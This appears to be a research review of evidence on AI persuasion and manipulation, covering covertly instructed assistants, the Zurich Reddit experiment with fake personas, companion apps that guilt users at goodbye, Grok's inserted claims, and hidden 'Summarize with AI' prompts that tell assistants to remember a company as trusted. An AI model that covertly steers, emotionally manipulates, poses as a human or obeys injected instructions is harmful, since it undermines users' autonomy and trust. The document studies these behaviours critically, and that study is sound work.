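This is much stronger evidence that the agent influenced the analysts than that they failed to notice. The agent made its case openly, and the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. Professionals asked to justify a method normally give a reason for using it, and few would add that a colleague suggested it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Going along may have been sensible, since both options were defensible and the analysts had about an hour to study an unfamiliar business.

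The analysts couldn't see that the agent's preference was arbitrary. This matters because an agent will have preferences even if nobody assigns them. When the researchers ran the agent without instructions to take sides, it made the same five choices in 91 percent of runs. A hundred analysts using that agent could all reach the same conclusion, and a reader would probably mistake this for independent agreement.

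The study has weaknesses. It used one task with artificial data, nearly a third of the analysts had two years of experience or less, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 people had started. But the influence on the analytical decisions was large enough to establish with a sample of 50. It is less clear whether an experienced agricultural economist would be as easy to lead.

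### People who notice and still follow

Noticing the steering does not always protect people from it. *AI Watchdog* cites a 2024 shopping experiment by Tobias Werner and colleagues in which people who correctly identified that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted. Similarly, everyone in the bookshop group with the labelled chatbot had read a warning, and more than half chose a sponsored book.

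*AI Watchdog* also reports its own experiment, in which 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with an AI that followed a script of manipulative tactics, such as flattery and favouring a brand. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged any of the scripted messages. Among people who received no help in spotting the tactics, 71.7 percent of decisions went the way the AI was pushing.

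People flagged flattery 4 percent of the time and followed the accompanying recommendation 77 percent of the time. They flagged the AI's claims to have human feelings or experiences 14 percent of the time, but still followed the accompanying recommendation 73.3 percent of the time. People who were better at recognising misinformation flagged more messages but weren't detectably less likely to follow the AI's recommendations. One type of warning reduced how often people followed the AI without increasing how often they flagged it.

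Flags may undercount how many people noticed the manipulation, because flagging a message takes deliberate effort and someone busy planning a trip may notice flattery and not bother. The decisions also had no real consequences. The experiment did not include an honest AI for comparison, so it is unclear how many people would have accepted the same hotel from an assistant that wasn't trying to manipulate them.

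People can also have good reasons to follow a recommendation they know is biased. A buyer who learns that the assistant favours one mattress knows to trust its praise less, but still doesn't know which mattress is better. Finding out takes an evening of reading reviews, and the promoted mattress might be fine. A buyer who thinks this through and takes it anyway hasn't been fooled, but looks the same in the data as one who noticed the bias, discounted the assistant's praise too little and bought the wrong mattress. To tell them apart, an experiment would need to promote options that are clearly worse than the alternatives and ask people about the steering before they choose.

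### Arguing back, and knowing it is an AI

In experiments by Geoff Tomaino and a co-author, described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people were less guarded when they were told they were talking with an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some of them that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with another participant, but a language model wrote the replies in both cases, with instructions to move each person towards the opposite view.

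People argued back less and were persuaded more when they thought they were talking with an AI. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that arguing with a machine is pointless. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. People who don't expect to change the other side's mind have less reason to come up with objections, and objections help protect their existing opinions.

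The design isolates the effect of what people believed about the other party well, because the same kind of model wrote to everyone. It is less conclusive about why that belief mattered. The experiment randomised the belief but not how much people argued, so people may also have trusted the AI more because they thought it had no stake in the matter. Few people feel strongly about when to exercise, and someone defending a political conviction might argue whether they thought they were talking to a person or an AI.

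This effect can't easily explain why AI did better than expert debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, because participants didn't know whether they were talking with a human or an AI. But it might give an AI a further advantage when the AI identifies itself, as commercial assistants normally do. The analysts who neither took a position nor questioned the agent's position may have behaved similarly, although nobody measured their reasons.

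Without a disclosure, people often can't tell an AI from a human in text. In 2025, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and a model at the same time, then decide which was the human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular sort of person, participants picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Without that instruction, they picked it 36 percent of the time, so, as in the bookshop, how much people noticed depended heavily on a few lines written by the operator.

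However, people can recognise an AI without recognising its aim. Everyone who used a chatbot in the bookshop could see that it was a chatbot, but most still reported no bias. Requiring AI systems to identify themselves would help people who are talking with an AI posing as a voter or an admirer, but it would do little for someone whose shopping assistant promotes a sponsor's products.

### What reports of noticing can show

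Psychologists have long known that people are often wrong about why they made a choice. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

Expertise may make people's reports of what influenced them less accurate. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. The prices swayed both groups' valuations about equally. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and cited the property's features and their professional judgement. The analysts in Anthropic's study gave similar accounts of their reasoning,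 although the researchers didn't ask them whether the AI agent had influenced them.

Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on an AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A form in which scientists declare how they used AI has this weakness. For example, an analyst could honestly report using the agent only to write code, even if the agent had also led them to choose a particular measure.

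Asking whether an assistant showed any bias can also lead people to report it, because the question suggests the idea and some will search their memory for something that fits. That may be why about 10 percent of people reported bias in the neutral chatbot. Leaving the question out, as Sabour and colleagues did, avoids the suggestion but misses people who noticed something and didn't think to write it down. The true rate of noticing is probably between the rates the two methods find. A study can reduce the problem by asking a general question first ("How did the conversation go?") and a specific one later.

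The timing of the question also matters, because people who know how something turned out tend to think they knew it all along, an error that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff documented in the 1970s. If researchers reveal the sponsorship before asking who had realised, many people will sincerely claim that they had. Salvi and colleagues avoided this by asking about bias before the debriefing. However, they made their second offer of $1 after it, so a person who gave up the book then may have felt manipulated only because of the researchers' explanation.

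Pride may keep participants from admitting that a chatbot fooled them, or lead them to claim they saw through it when they didn't. Asking which products the chatbot favoured helps to catch these false claims, because a person who noticed nothing will mostly guess wrong. Paying people for correct answers would be better still, because it would give those with a vague suspicion a reason to voice it.

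These problems don't affect the measurements of influence, because random assignment shows that the persuasive chatbot changed people's choices, whatever they say about it. Self-reports are better suited to the narrower purpose of predicting how many people will complain. In the bookshop, about 15 in 100 users of the covert chatbot said it was biased, compared with about 10 in 100 users of the neutral one. A consumer agency would have to survey nearly 700 users of each chatbot to distinguish those rates with reasonable confidence.

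## Field experiments: persuasion in ordinary use

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. A field experiment still assigns people at random but then lets them behave roughly as they normally would, so it also measures how often an AI gets a chance to persuade anyone. In the one long field experiment on covert persuasion by an AI assistant, the basic-income study by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. The assistant seldom got a chance to persuade people, and it changed few minds when it did.

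### Eight weeks with a covert advocate

The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up to use a working assistant much like ChatGPT. During the first month, participants got used to it by doing paid tasks, such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant received a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on basic income, or for a randomly chosen side if they were neutral. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these two groups (632 people) had the open conversation with a persuasive chatbot, while everyone else chatted about autumn. Participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they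 held at least ten conversations.

Under the hidden instruction, the assistant was supposed to mention basic income in passing when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, and to add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. For example, a supporter of basic income who asked about coping with a layoff might get the usual advice on severance pay, followed by a remark that some people favour a basic income but that it would be very expensive. A second model checked these additions, and if a closing paragraph seemed forced, the software deleted it before the user saw it.

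Basic income should have been an easy subject for AI persuasion. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians in both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it comes up naturally in everyday questions about money. AI companies also have a plausible interest in it, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that has studied its effects.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
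|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion, everyone assigned | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Increase in "trying to persuade me" ratings | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 |
| Increase in "felt biased" ratings | 0.12 standard deviations | 1.28 |

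The covert estimate for the $1,500 question is compatible with effects from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. The researchers also asked one question about basic income every week, and they detected no effect in any of the seven weekly surveys and no sign that one was building up.

### Few openings, and fewer taken

People in the covert group had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 each. The assistant mentioned basic income in roughly 3.4 percent of them, which is just over two per person.

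The researchers had expected nearly everyone to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and put suggested questions about economic topics on the home page. All three groups saw these features. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had encountered a mention. At the earlier pace, reaching 60 percent would have taken another 11 weeks.

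Most other political subjects would have offered even fewer opportunities for persuasion. Abortion came up in 0.04 percent of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3 percent, and the war in Iran in 0.7 percent. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent, and everyday questions about money and work in another 4.5 percent.

Each person also had about 18 conversations containing a message that, according to a classifier, could have led the assistant to bring up basic income. The assistant did so in only 11 percent of them. A less cautious operator could therefore have reached more people, even if they were no more interested in economics, though at a greater risk of annoying them.

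### Reaching people and convincing them

Among the people the covert argument reached, the effect was about 0.07, which is the 0.034 for everyone assigned divided by 0.51, the increase in the share who met the argument. (The figure of 60 percent is higher because it counts any mention, including neutral ones.)

Covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of open persuasion, and the rarity of these conversations explains only part of the gap. Only 51% of the people assigned were reached, which accounts for a factor of about two. The remaining factor of about five arises because the people reached were persuaded less than people in the open conversation, who moved by 0.36. If they had moved as far, the average for everyone assigned would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18, which is five times what the researchers found. Chance can't explain this difference, because the confidence interval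 for people reached only goes up to 0.136.

One likely reason is that the covert arguments were short. In the political experiments, models that made more claims were more persuasive, and a model can't make many claims in a passing remark. The assistant also sometimes argued half-heartedly. When it argued against basic income, for example, it often began by acknowledging the benefits.

Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, whereas people in the covert group might have read the argument several weeks before the final survey. In earlier experiments, around 40 percent of the effect of a political conversation remained after a month. At that rate, an effect of 0.36 would fall to about 0.14, which is still twice the effect among people the covert argument reached. For users whose conversations gave the AI an opening to raise the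 subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.14 among those the argument reached. But these users had chosen to talk about money or work that day, so they were not a random sample.

Having more persuasive conversations didn't visibly increase the effect on people's opinions. The researchers used conversations from the first month to predict who would offer the most openings for persuasion. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions did not move further. This is only weak evidence that repetition doesn't help. Covertly steered users averaged 1.2 such conversations, so if each one had added the same amount, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more than the bottom third, which is too small a difference for an experiment of this size to detect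 reliably.

In a smaller test from the first month, the researchers paid everyone to discuss social media with the assistant. It had secret instructions to argue to half of the users that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the other half a balanced account. The covert argument moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero.

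This is about half the effect of the open conversation about basic income and five times the effect of the eight weeks of covert persuasion. The ratios are rough because the topics differ, but the result suggests that hiding the aim doesn't in itself make persuasion weak. Once users raise a subject themselves, an assistant can argue about it at length without seeming to have an agenda.

### What users sensed

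Covertly steered users were slightly more likely than the control group to feel that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them. On five-point scales, they were also 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it and 0.13 points less willing to recommend it to a friend. These differences were barely statistically significant. Steered users trusted the assistant about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages.

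Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could drive away some of its customers by secretly persuading them. That is plausible, but people who say they might leave don't always do so. The message counts can't show whether secret persuasion would drive people away, because participants who stopped using the assistant lost their weekly $4.

An average increase of 0.13 points could mean that about one user in eight raised their rating by a full point and the rest noticed nothing. That would be about as low as the rates of noticing in the bookshop. But per 100 people, the bookshop's covert chatbot gained about 14 extra sponsored choices, while the covert political assistant gained about one extra supporter. A political operator seems to gain much less for the suspicion it causes.

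Covert persuasion also didn't clearly cause less suspicion than open persuasion for the same change of opinion. In both cases, people's sense that the AI was trying to persuade them rose by about four times as much as their opinions changed, measured in standard deviations. The ratio for covert persuasion is uncertain because opinions changed so little. But the finding resembles the bookshop result, where the chatbots seem to have avoided notice mainly by persuading less.

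Pushing harder would probably have annoyed people. The researchers took 437 opening messages from covert conversations and generated new replies using the instructions for open persuasion. They then scored the original covert replies and the new ones with a reward model, a program trained to predict which replies people prefer. The covert reply scored higher in 67 percent of pairs, and in 80 percent of the pairs in which the openly persuasive reply mentioned basic income. No users read the new replies, so the scores only predict which replies people would have preferred.

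### How often people bring up politics

If an assistant persuades best when users raise the subject, the risk depends heavily on how often they do. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 percent, or roughly 25 conversations.

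A small share of conversations can still involve a larger share of people. The average user in the covert group had 65 conversations in eight weeks. At this rate, there would be roughly one conversation about elections for every three such users.

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), published by the newsletter Free Systems, uses Anthropic's data from April and May. By its narrower definition, politics made up about half a percent of American conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3 percent of the political conversations ended with advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primary elections in May, the share of conversations about politics rose about 20 percent compared with states that voted later.

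The general election had a much bigger effect. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10 percent of American conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in September. In the weeks before the 2024 vote, election-related activity reached just over 1 percent of use, according to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*. The 2024 figure covers weeks instead of a single day and includes use through other companies' software, so comparing the two doesn't show exactly how much election-related use has grown.

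Most people wanted information, such as how to register to vote or what a candidate's positions were. But requests for help with comparing the options or making a choice were far more common when the question was about a contest that gets little attention, such as a ballot measure or the election of a judge.

A voter who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar judge on Election Day has raised the subject, probably has no firm opinion, and will vote before the effect of the answer can fade. Such questions weaken the argument that political persuasion by assistants will stay rare. The experiments on candidates support this, since AI moved people much more on a Massachusetts ballot measure than on Trump and Harris. Velez and colleagues finished collecting data on 1 October, a month before the election, so their experiment can't show what a covert instruction would have done on Election Day.

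### The cost of a persuaded voter

Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues used one figure, the cost per persuaded voter, to account for both reaching people and convincing them. It is the cost of getting one person to take in the message divided by the share of those people who change sides. If a campaign pays $4 to get each person into a conversation and 8 in 100 change sides, each persuaded voter costs $50.

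Simon reports that Chen and colleagues estimated the cost per persuaded voter at $48 to $75 for AI and $100 for traditional campaigning. With $1 million, a campaign could therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people using AI, compared with 10,000 using traditional methods. This saving is worthwhile but modest. Generating the text costs almost nothing, so a cheaper model would barely change the total. Chen and colleagues also judged that traditional campaigning was much easier to expand.

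CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how midterm campaigns experimented with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which only 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more, which may give an AI plenty of time to argue.

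These costs would be much lower for a company that already runs a popular assistant, because it doesn't have to pay for people's attention and can add a hidden instruction for almost nothing. If covert argument gained one percentage point of support, as in the basic-income experiment, a company with a million users in a state would gain 10,000 supporters. The true effect on support for basic income could be zero, and the company might lose customers. Even so, cost per voter is less useful for judging what an assistant's owner could do than for predicting what campaigns will do.

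### The Reddit experiment

An operator can also look for people who are already asking for counterarguments. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with millions of members, people post an opinion and invite others to change it. A poster who is persuaded awards the commenter a "delta".

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write more than 1,700 comments there, through accounts that posed as ordinary members. Some comments responded only to the post. Others were tailored to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as inferred by a second model from their earlier posts. A third set came from a model trained on past comments that had won deltas.

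The researchers' draft paper reported that 9 to 18 percent of the AI comments won a delta, depending on the type of comment, compared with about 3 percent of comments by human members. Personalised comments did only slightly better than those that responded just to the post. Linch puts the AI accounts at the 98th percentile of real users.

The accounts also used false identities. Linch's examples include a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers falsely told the models that the forum's users had given informed consent. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators found out about the experiment only when the researchers contacted them after it ended.

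The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands. The university's ethics commission issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the researchers decided not to publish the paper. By contrast, everyone in the basic-income experiment had agreed to take part and knew they might encounter persuasive information.

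The Reddit figures are weak evidence, and not only because the paper is missing. The researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters. The human figure includes every casual remark, even one-line comments and those posted after the argument was over, while the AI accounts were built to win deltas. People can also award a delta as a public courtesy or for a small change of view. The forum attracts people who say they are willing to change their minds.

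The false identities also make it hard to tell what persuaded people. Someone who reads an assault survivor's account is responding to testimony, which would be good evidence if it were true, so a high success rate for such comments can't show that the models made better arguments than people do.

Linch replies that the lack of ethics makes the experiment more realistic, because real manipulators will lie too. That is a fair point about tactics, and the experiment shows that AI accounts can argue on a busy forum for months without the moderators stopping them. Linch also thinks that laboratory tests may understate what models can do. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments GPT-4o wrote in the style of this forum, the model reached only about the 78th percentile. But the contractors were rating an argument's quality, while the forum's posters were deciding whether to award a delta, so comparing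 the two percentiles doesn't show how much laboratory tests understate persuasiveness.

### What the gap means

Before the basic-income results appeared, Simon, Tadepalli and Linch had all argued that experiments exaggerate AI's influence on the world. Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part; he thinks getting someone's attention is difficult and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. The field experiment supports him on both points. The researchers paid people to use the assistant every week, which solved much of the attention problem, but four in ten still never encountered the subject, and the rest mostly kept their opinions.

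Tadepalli describes the experiments as persuasion on easy mode, because participants volunteer their attention, treat the AI as a trusted source, and probably don't hold their opinions very strongly. In the basic-income study, the gap between the open conversation and the covert assistant came from how people encountered the argument. Weakly held opinions can't explain it, because Velez and colleagues drew both groups at random from the same pool, so they should have been equally persuadable.

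Tadepalli also looks for AI's influence in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He adds that foreign influence operations using ChatGPT have attracted almost no audience.

The election result is weak evidence about conversational AI, because an advertisement made with AI can't answer a viewer's objections. Polls also miss for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a one-point effect in either direction. The result does count against dramatic claims, since somebody would probably have noticed if AI had given one party a double-digit advantage among most voters.

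Linch relies mainly on a general impression of AI's real-world effects. Such an impression can miss covert persuasion, because successful cases are the least likely to be discovered. The field experiment is better evidence because the researchers knew exactly who had the hidden instruction.

Velez and colleagues go further and argue that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to cause a backlash. Their own test with social media casts some doubt on this, since the assistant hid its aim and still had a noticeable effect. It had that effect because the conversation was already about the right subject, so covert persuasion may be weak mainly when the assistant has to change the subject.

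The researchers acknowledge several limits. The experiment covered a single issue, and they would expect even smaller effects on a more polarised one. Paying people to hold conversations and adding economic prompts probably created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. Other choices made the assistant less persuasive. It had only a written instruction, with no additional training in persuasion, was told to stay brief, and did not draw on biased sources. Participants had used it for only a month and had read a warning that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have put them on guard.

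The restrained instruction is probably the most important of these limits, because the assistant used only about one opening in nine. An operator willing to use half of them would have delivered far more arguments, but nobody knows whether this would have persuaded users or led them to switch assistants. Training might not have helped much if the assistant still had only two sentences to make its case. Longer familiarity could matter, but the evidence so far is thin. The covert effect was 0.060 among people who had trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 among those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

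The effect may also depend on whom the assistant targets. This assistant always argued against what a person already thought, which suits a test of persuasion but not every campaign. In the petition experiments, AI increased signatures mostly among people who already supported the cause. An assistant that quietly reminded supporters to vote would have had an easier task, and a survey of opinions about basic income would not have measured its effect.

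The dispute is also almost entirely about politics. Someone shopping with an AI assistant raises the subject, wants a recommendation and often has no earlier opinion about the products, so the obstacles that Simon and Tadepalli describe would do little to protect them. No comparable field experiment has followed shoppers for months, and the small effect found in politics is a poor guide to what such an experiment would find.

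## Observation of deployed assistants, campaigns and autonomous agents

Outside experiments, advertisers pay to appear beside chatbot answers, companion apps plead with users to stay, and at least two agents have pressured strangers who maintain software. These cases show what operators and agents attempt, but rarely whether it worked, because there is no control group. They also leave out attempts that nobody noticed.

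### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Adults on the free and low-cost Go plans may see them, but the more expensive plans have none. By the end of August, advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is less than $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, many of whom see no ads. The number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, to more than 100,000 by 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

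EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI picks an ad to show in ChatGPT. Software turns the conversation into search queries and looks for ads that match. A language model also interprets the conversation and selects candidate ads. After checks for relevance and policy compliance, an auction determines which ad appears and what the advertiser pays. The ad goes below ChatGPT's reply, and another model writes a neutral introduction to it.

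OpenAI promises that ads don't affect ChatGPT's replies. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads run on separate systems, and ChatGPT can't see an ad unless the user shares it. Advertisers can't shape or rank answers, and they receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI takes no political advertising and shows no ads near conversations about politics or personal health.

If personalisation is on, the system can also use past chats and memory to choose an ad. The advertiser never sees this information but still benefits from it. The published rules have changed as the business has grown. In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that when several ads were eligible, the most relevant would be shown first. By October, the help page also listed advertisers' bids as a factor.

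Anyone can see how the ads are labeled and placed. It is harder to confirm that the answers are independent of the ads, because the evidence is OpenAI's own description of systems that outsiders can't inspect. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them. This suggests that people don't much mind the ads, but it is weak evidence that the answers are neutral, since most people in the bookshop experiment didn't report bias even when the assistant was steering them.

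Separating the two systems also doesn't rule out a slower kind of influence. A company that earns money when people compare products has some reason to build an assistant that encourages them to do so, even if no advertiser ever changes an answer. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent and puts trust before revenue. There is no public evidence that it has done otherwise, but the incentive is new.

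### Sponsored agents and shopping assistants

In September 2026, OpenAI began testing an ad format much closer to the persuasive chatbots studied in experiments. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reports that some American users who click an ad can start a labelled conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. They can explain what they want, ask questions and follow a link to the advertiser's website. OpenAI keeps this conversation separate from the user's original ChatGPT conversation.

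The label tells users whose interests the agent serves, which is better than hiding the sponsor, but a label didn't clearly reduce sponsored choices in the bookshop. Nobody outside OpenAI has published results for sponsored agents, so it is unclear whether people are more careful with an agent they have chosen to talk to. They may be less careful, because they have just left an assistant they trust and are still in the same app.

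In February 2026, Google said it had no plans for ads in its Gemini assistant, although it showed them in its AI search tools, according to *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?* (Rumage, 2026). Anthropic said it would keep ads out of Claude. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, except in some regions. These ads reach people later and in another app, where they may not connect the ads with the conversation.

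Amazon said in October 2025 that customers who used its shopping assistant, Rufus, were 60 percent more likely to complete a purchase. The figure compares people who chose to use Rufus with people who didn't, so it can't show how many sales Rufus caused. Someone who asks how a particular tent copes with rain is probably already closer to buying a tent than someone who is only browsing.

Sellers also try to influence the assistant itself. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft described websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons hid an instruction. Clicking the button opened the user's own assistant and told it to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies, but didn't measure whether anyone received different recommendations afterwards. If the trick works, an assistant with memory could acquire a hidden objective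 that neither its developer nor its user chose.

### Companion apps at the goodbye

The best evidence of manipulation in a deployed product concerns AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what happens when a user says goodbye. Across three sets of conversations, 11 to 23 percent included a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest. An app that earns money from attention therefore often receives a signal that a user is about to leave.

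The researchers tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people checked each reply for emotional manipulation. The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai, with an average of 37.4 percent across these five apps. The sixth, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

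The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, demanding an answer and hinting that the user would miss something by leaving. In about one in eight manipulative replies, the companion acted as if the user needed its permission to leave.

To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes. They then told everyone to say goodbye and randomly assigned the reply each person received.

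| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average time before leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell (control) | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
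| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

The study's best-known figure, a 14-fold increase in engagement, comes from the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" reply. In absolute terms, that tactic gained about three messages and 82 seconds. People were also often reluctant to continue. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated, often politely, that they were leaving.

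Curiosity seemed to explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" reply, while anger led them to write back briefly after the other replies. Enjoyment and guilt didn't appear to keep people talking. Guilt may matter more for real users, since someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year has more reason to feel guilty about leaving than a stranger does after 15 minutes. Participants had also been told to say goodbye, so many of them probably didn't need to leave.

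The most effective tactic, the "one more thing" reply, also drew the fewest objections. Only 4 percent of the people who kept writing after it reacted negatively, compared with 33 percent after the companion grabbed their arm. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it, especially when the language was needy or coercive. De Freitas suggested in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that companies reconsider the tactics, or perhaps use only some of them. A company that used only some would probably keep the "one more thing" reply and drop the needy language, which would give users less to complain about without reducing their reason to stay.

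Noticing the manipulation gave people some protection. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, reports that curiosity did less to keep people in the conversation when they saw the reply as manipulative.

The audit can't show that anybody planned what the companions wrote. De Freitas and colleagues take the absence of manipulative replies from Flourish as a sign that design matters, and it probably does. But three of the apps let users create the characters, and a model trained on romantic fiction may produce possessive lovers without any instruction. Training on engagement could produce the same behavior, as the theory of steering predicts. The goodbyes also came abruptly, after four messages, which may have prompted some of the "leaving already?" replies.

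### Grok's unprompted claims

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. Velez and colleagues mention several, including ones about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and that the change directed it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. It promised to publish the instructions and to review changes more strictly.

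Users spotted the problem within hours, mainly because Grok's replies were public and easy to compare, and because South African politics was obviously out of place in an answer about baseball. The covert assistant in the basic-income experiment kept to private conversations on related subjects, and its users barely noticed.

A less blatant case followed in July 2025, when users saw from Grok's displayed searches that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions about topics such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that, as an xAI product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. xAI changed the model's instructions to stop this. If that explanation is right, an owner's opinions can bias an assistant's answers without the owner asking for it.

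Neither episode came with before-and-after measurements of readers' beliefs. The first may have damaged trust in Grok more than it spread the claim, but that is a guess.

### Influence operations and their reach

AI developers publish reports on the propaganda campaigns they find their customers running. In May 2024, OpenAI described five covert operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models for tasks such as writing comments, translating articles and inventing names for fake accounts. It rated each on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised before he joined OpenAI. The scale runs from 1, for an operation that stays within one community on one platform, to 6, for one that provokes a policy response or a call to violence. None scored higher than 2, meaning that the operations posted on several platforms but real people didn't widely take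 up their material.

In April 2025, Anthropic reported a more automated operation, in which a commercial service used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote the comments and decided when each persona should like, share, reply to or ignore a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic thought the service was aiming for lasting relationships instead of viral posts. If so, a scale based on how far content spreads would underrate the operation.

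These reports are good evidence of what the operators did, since the developers could read the operators' prompts, but weaker evidence of the effects. A developer can count followers and replies on a public platform, but it can't see whether anyone changed their mind, and some of the followers may be fake. A company that finds propagandists among its customers also has an interest in reporting that they achieved little. Developers also can't see operators who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

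A 2025 independent study by Morgan Wack and colleagues examined a Russia-linked website that began using GPT-3 in 2023 to rewrite news stories. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. The documented benefit to the propagandists was therefore mostly that they could publish more articles at lower cost. This fits the lack of visible mass persuasion so far, because most propaganda sites were already struggling to find readers, and writing more articles doesn't solve that.

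### Campaigns that target the chatbot

An operator whose websites attract few readers may still be able to reach people through chatbots. The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages, has few human visitors. In early 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that the network's real audience might be AI systems that collect text from the web, and called the practice "LLM grooming".

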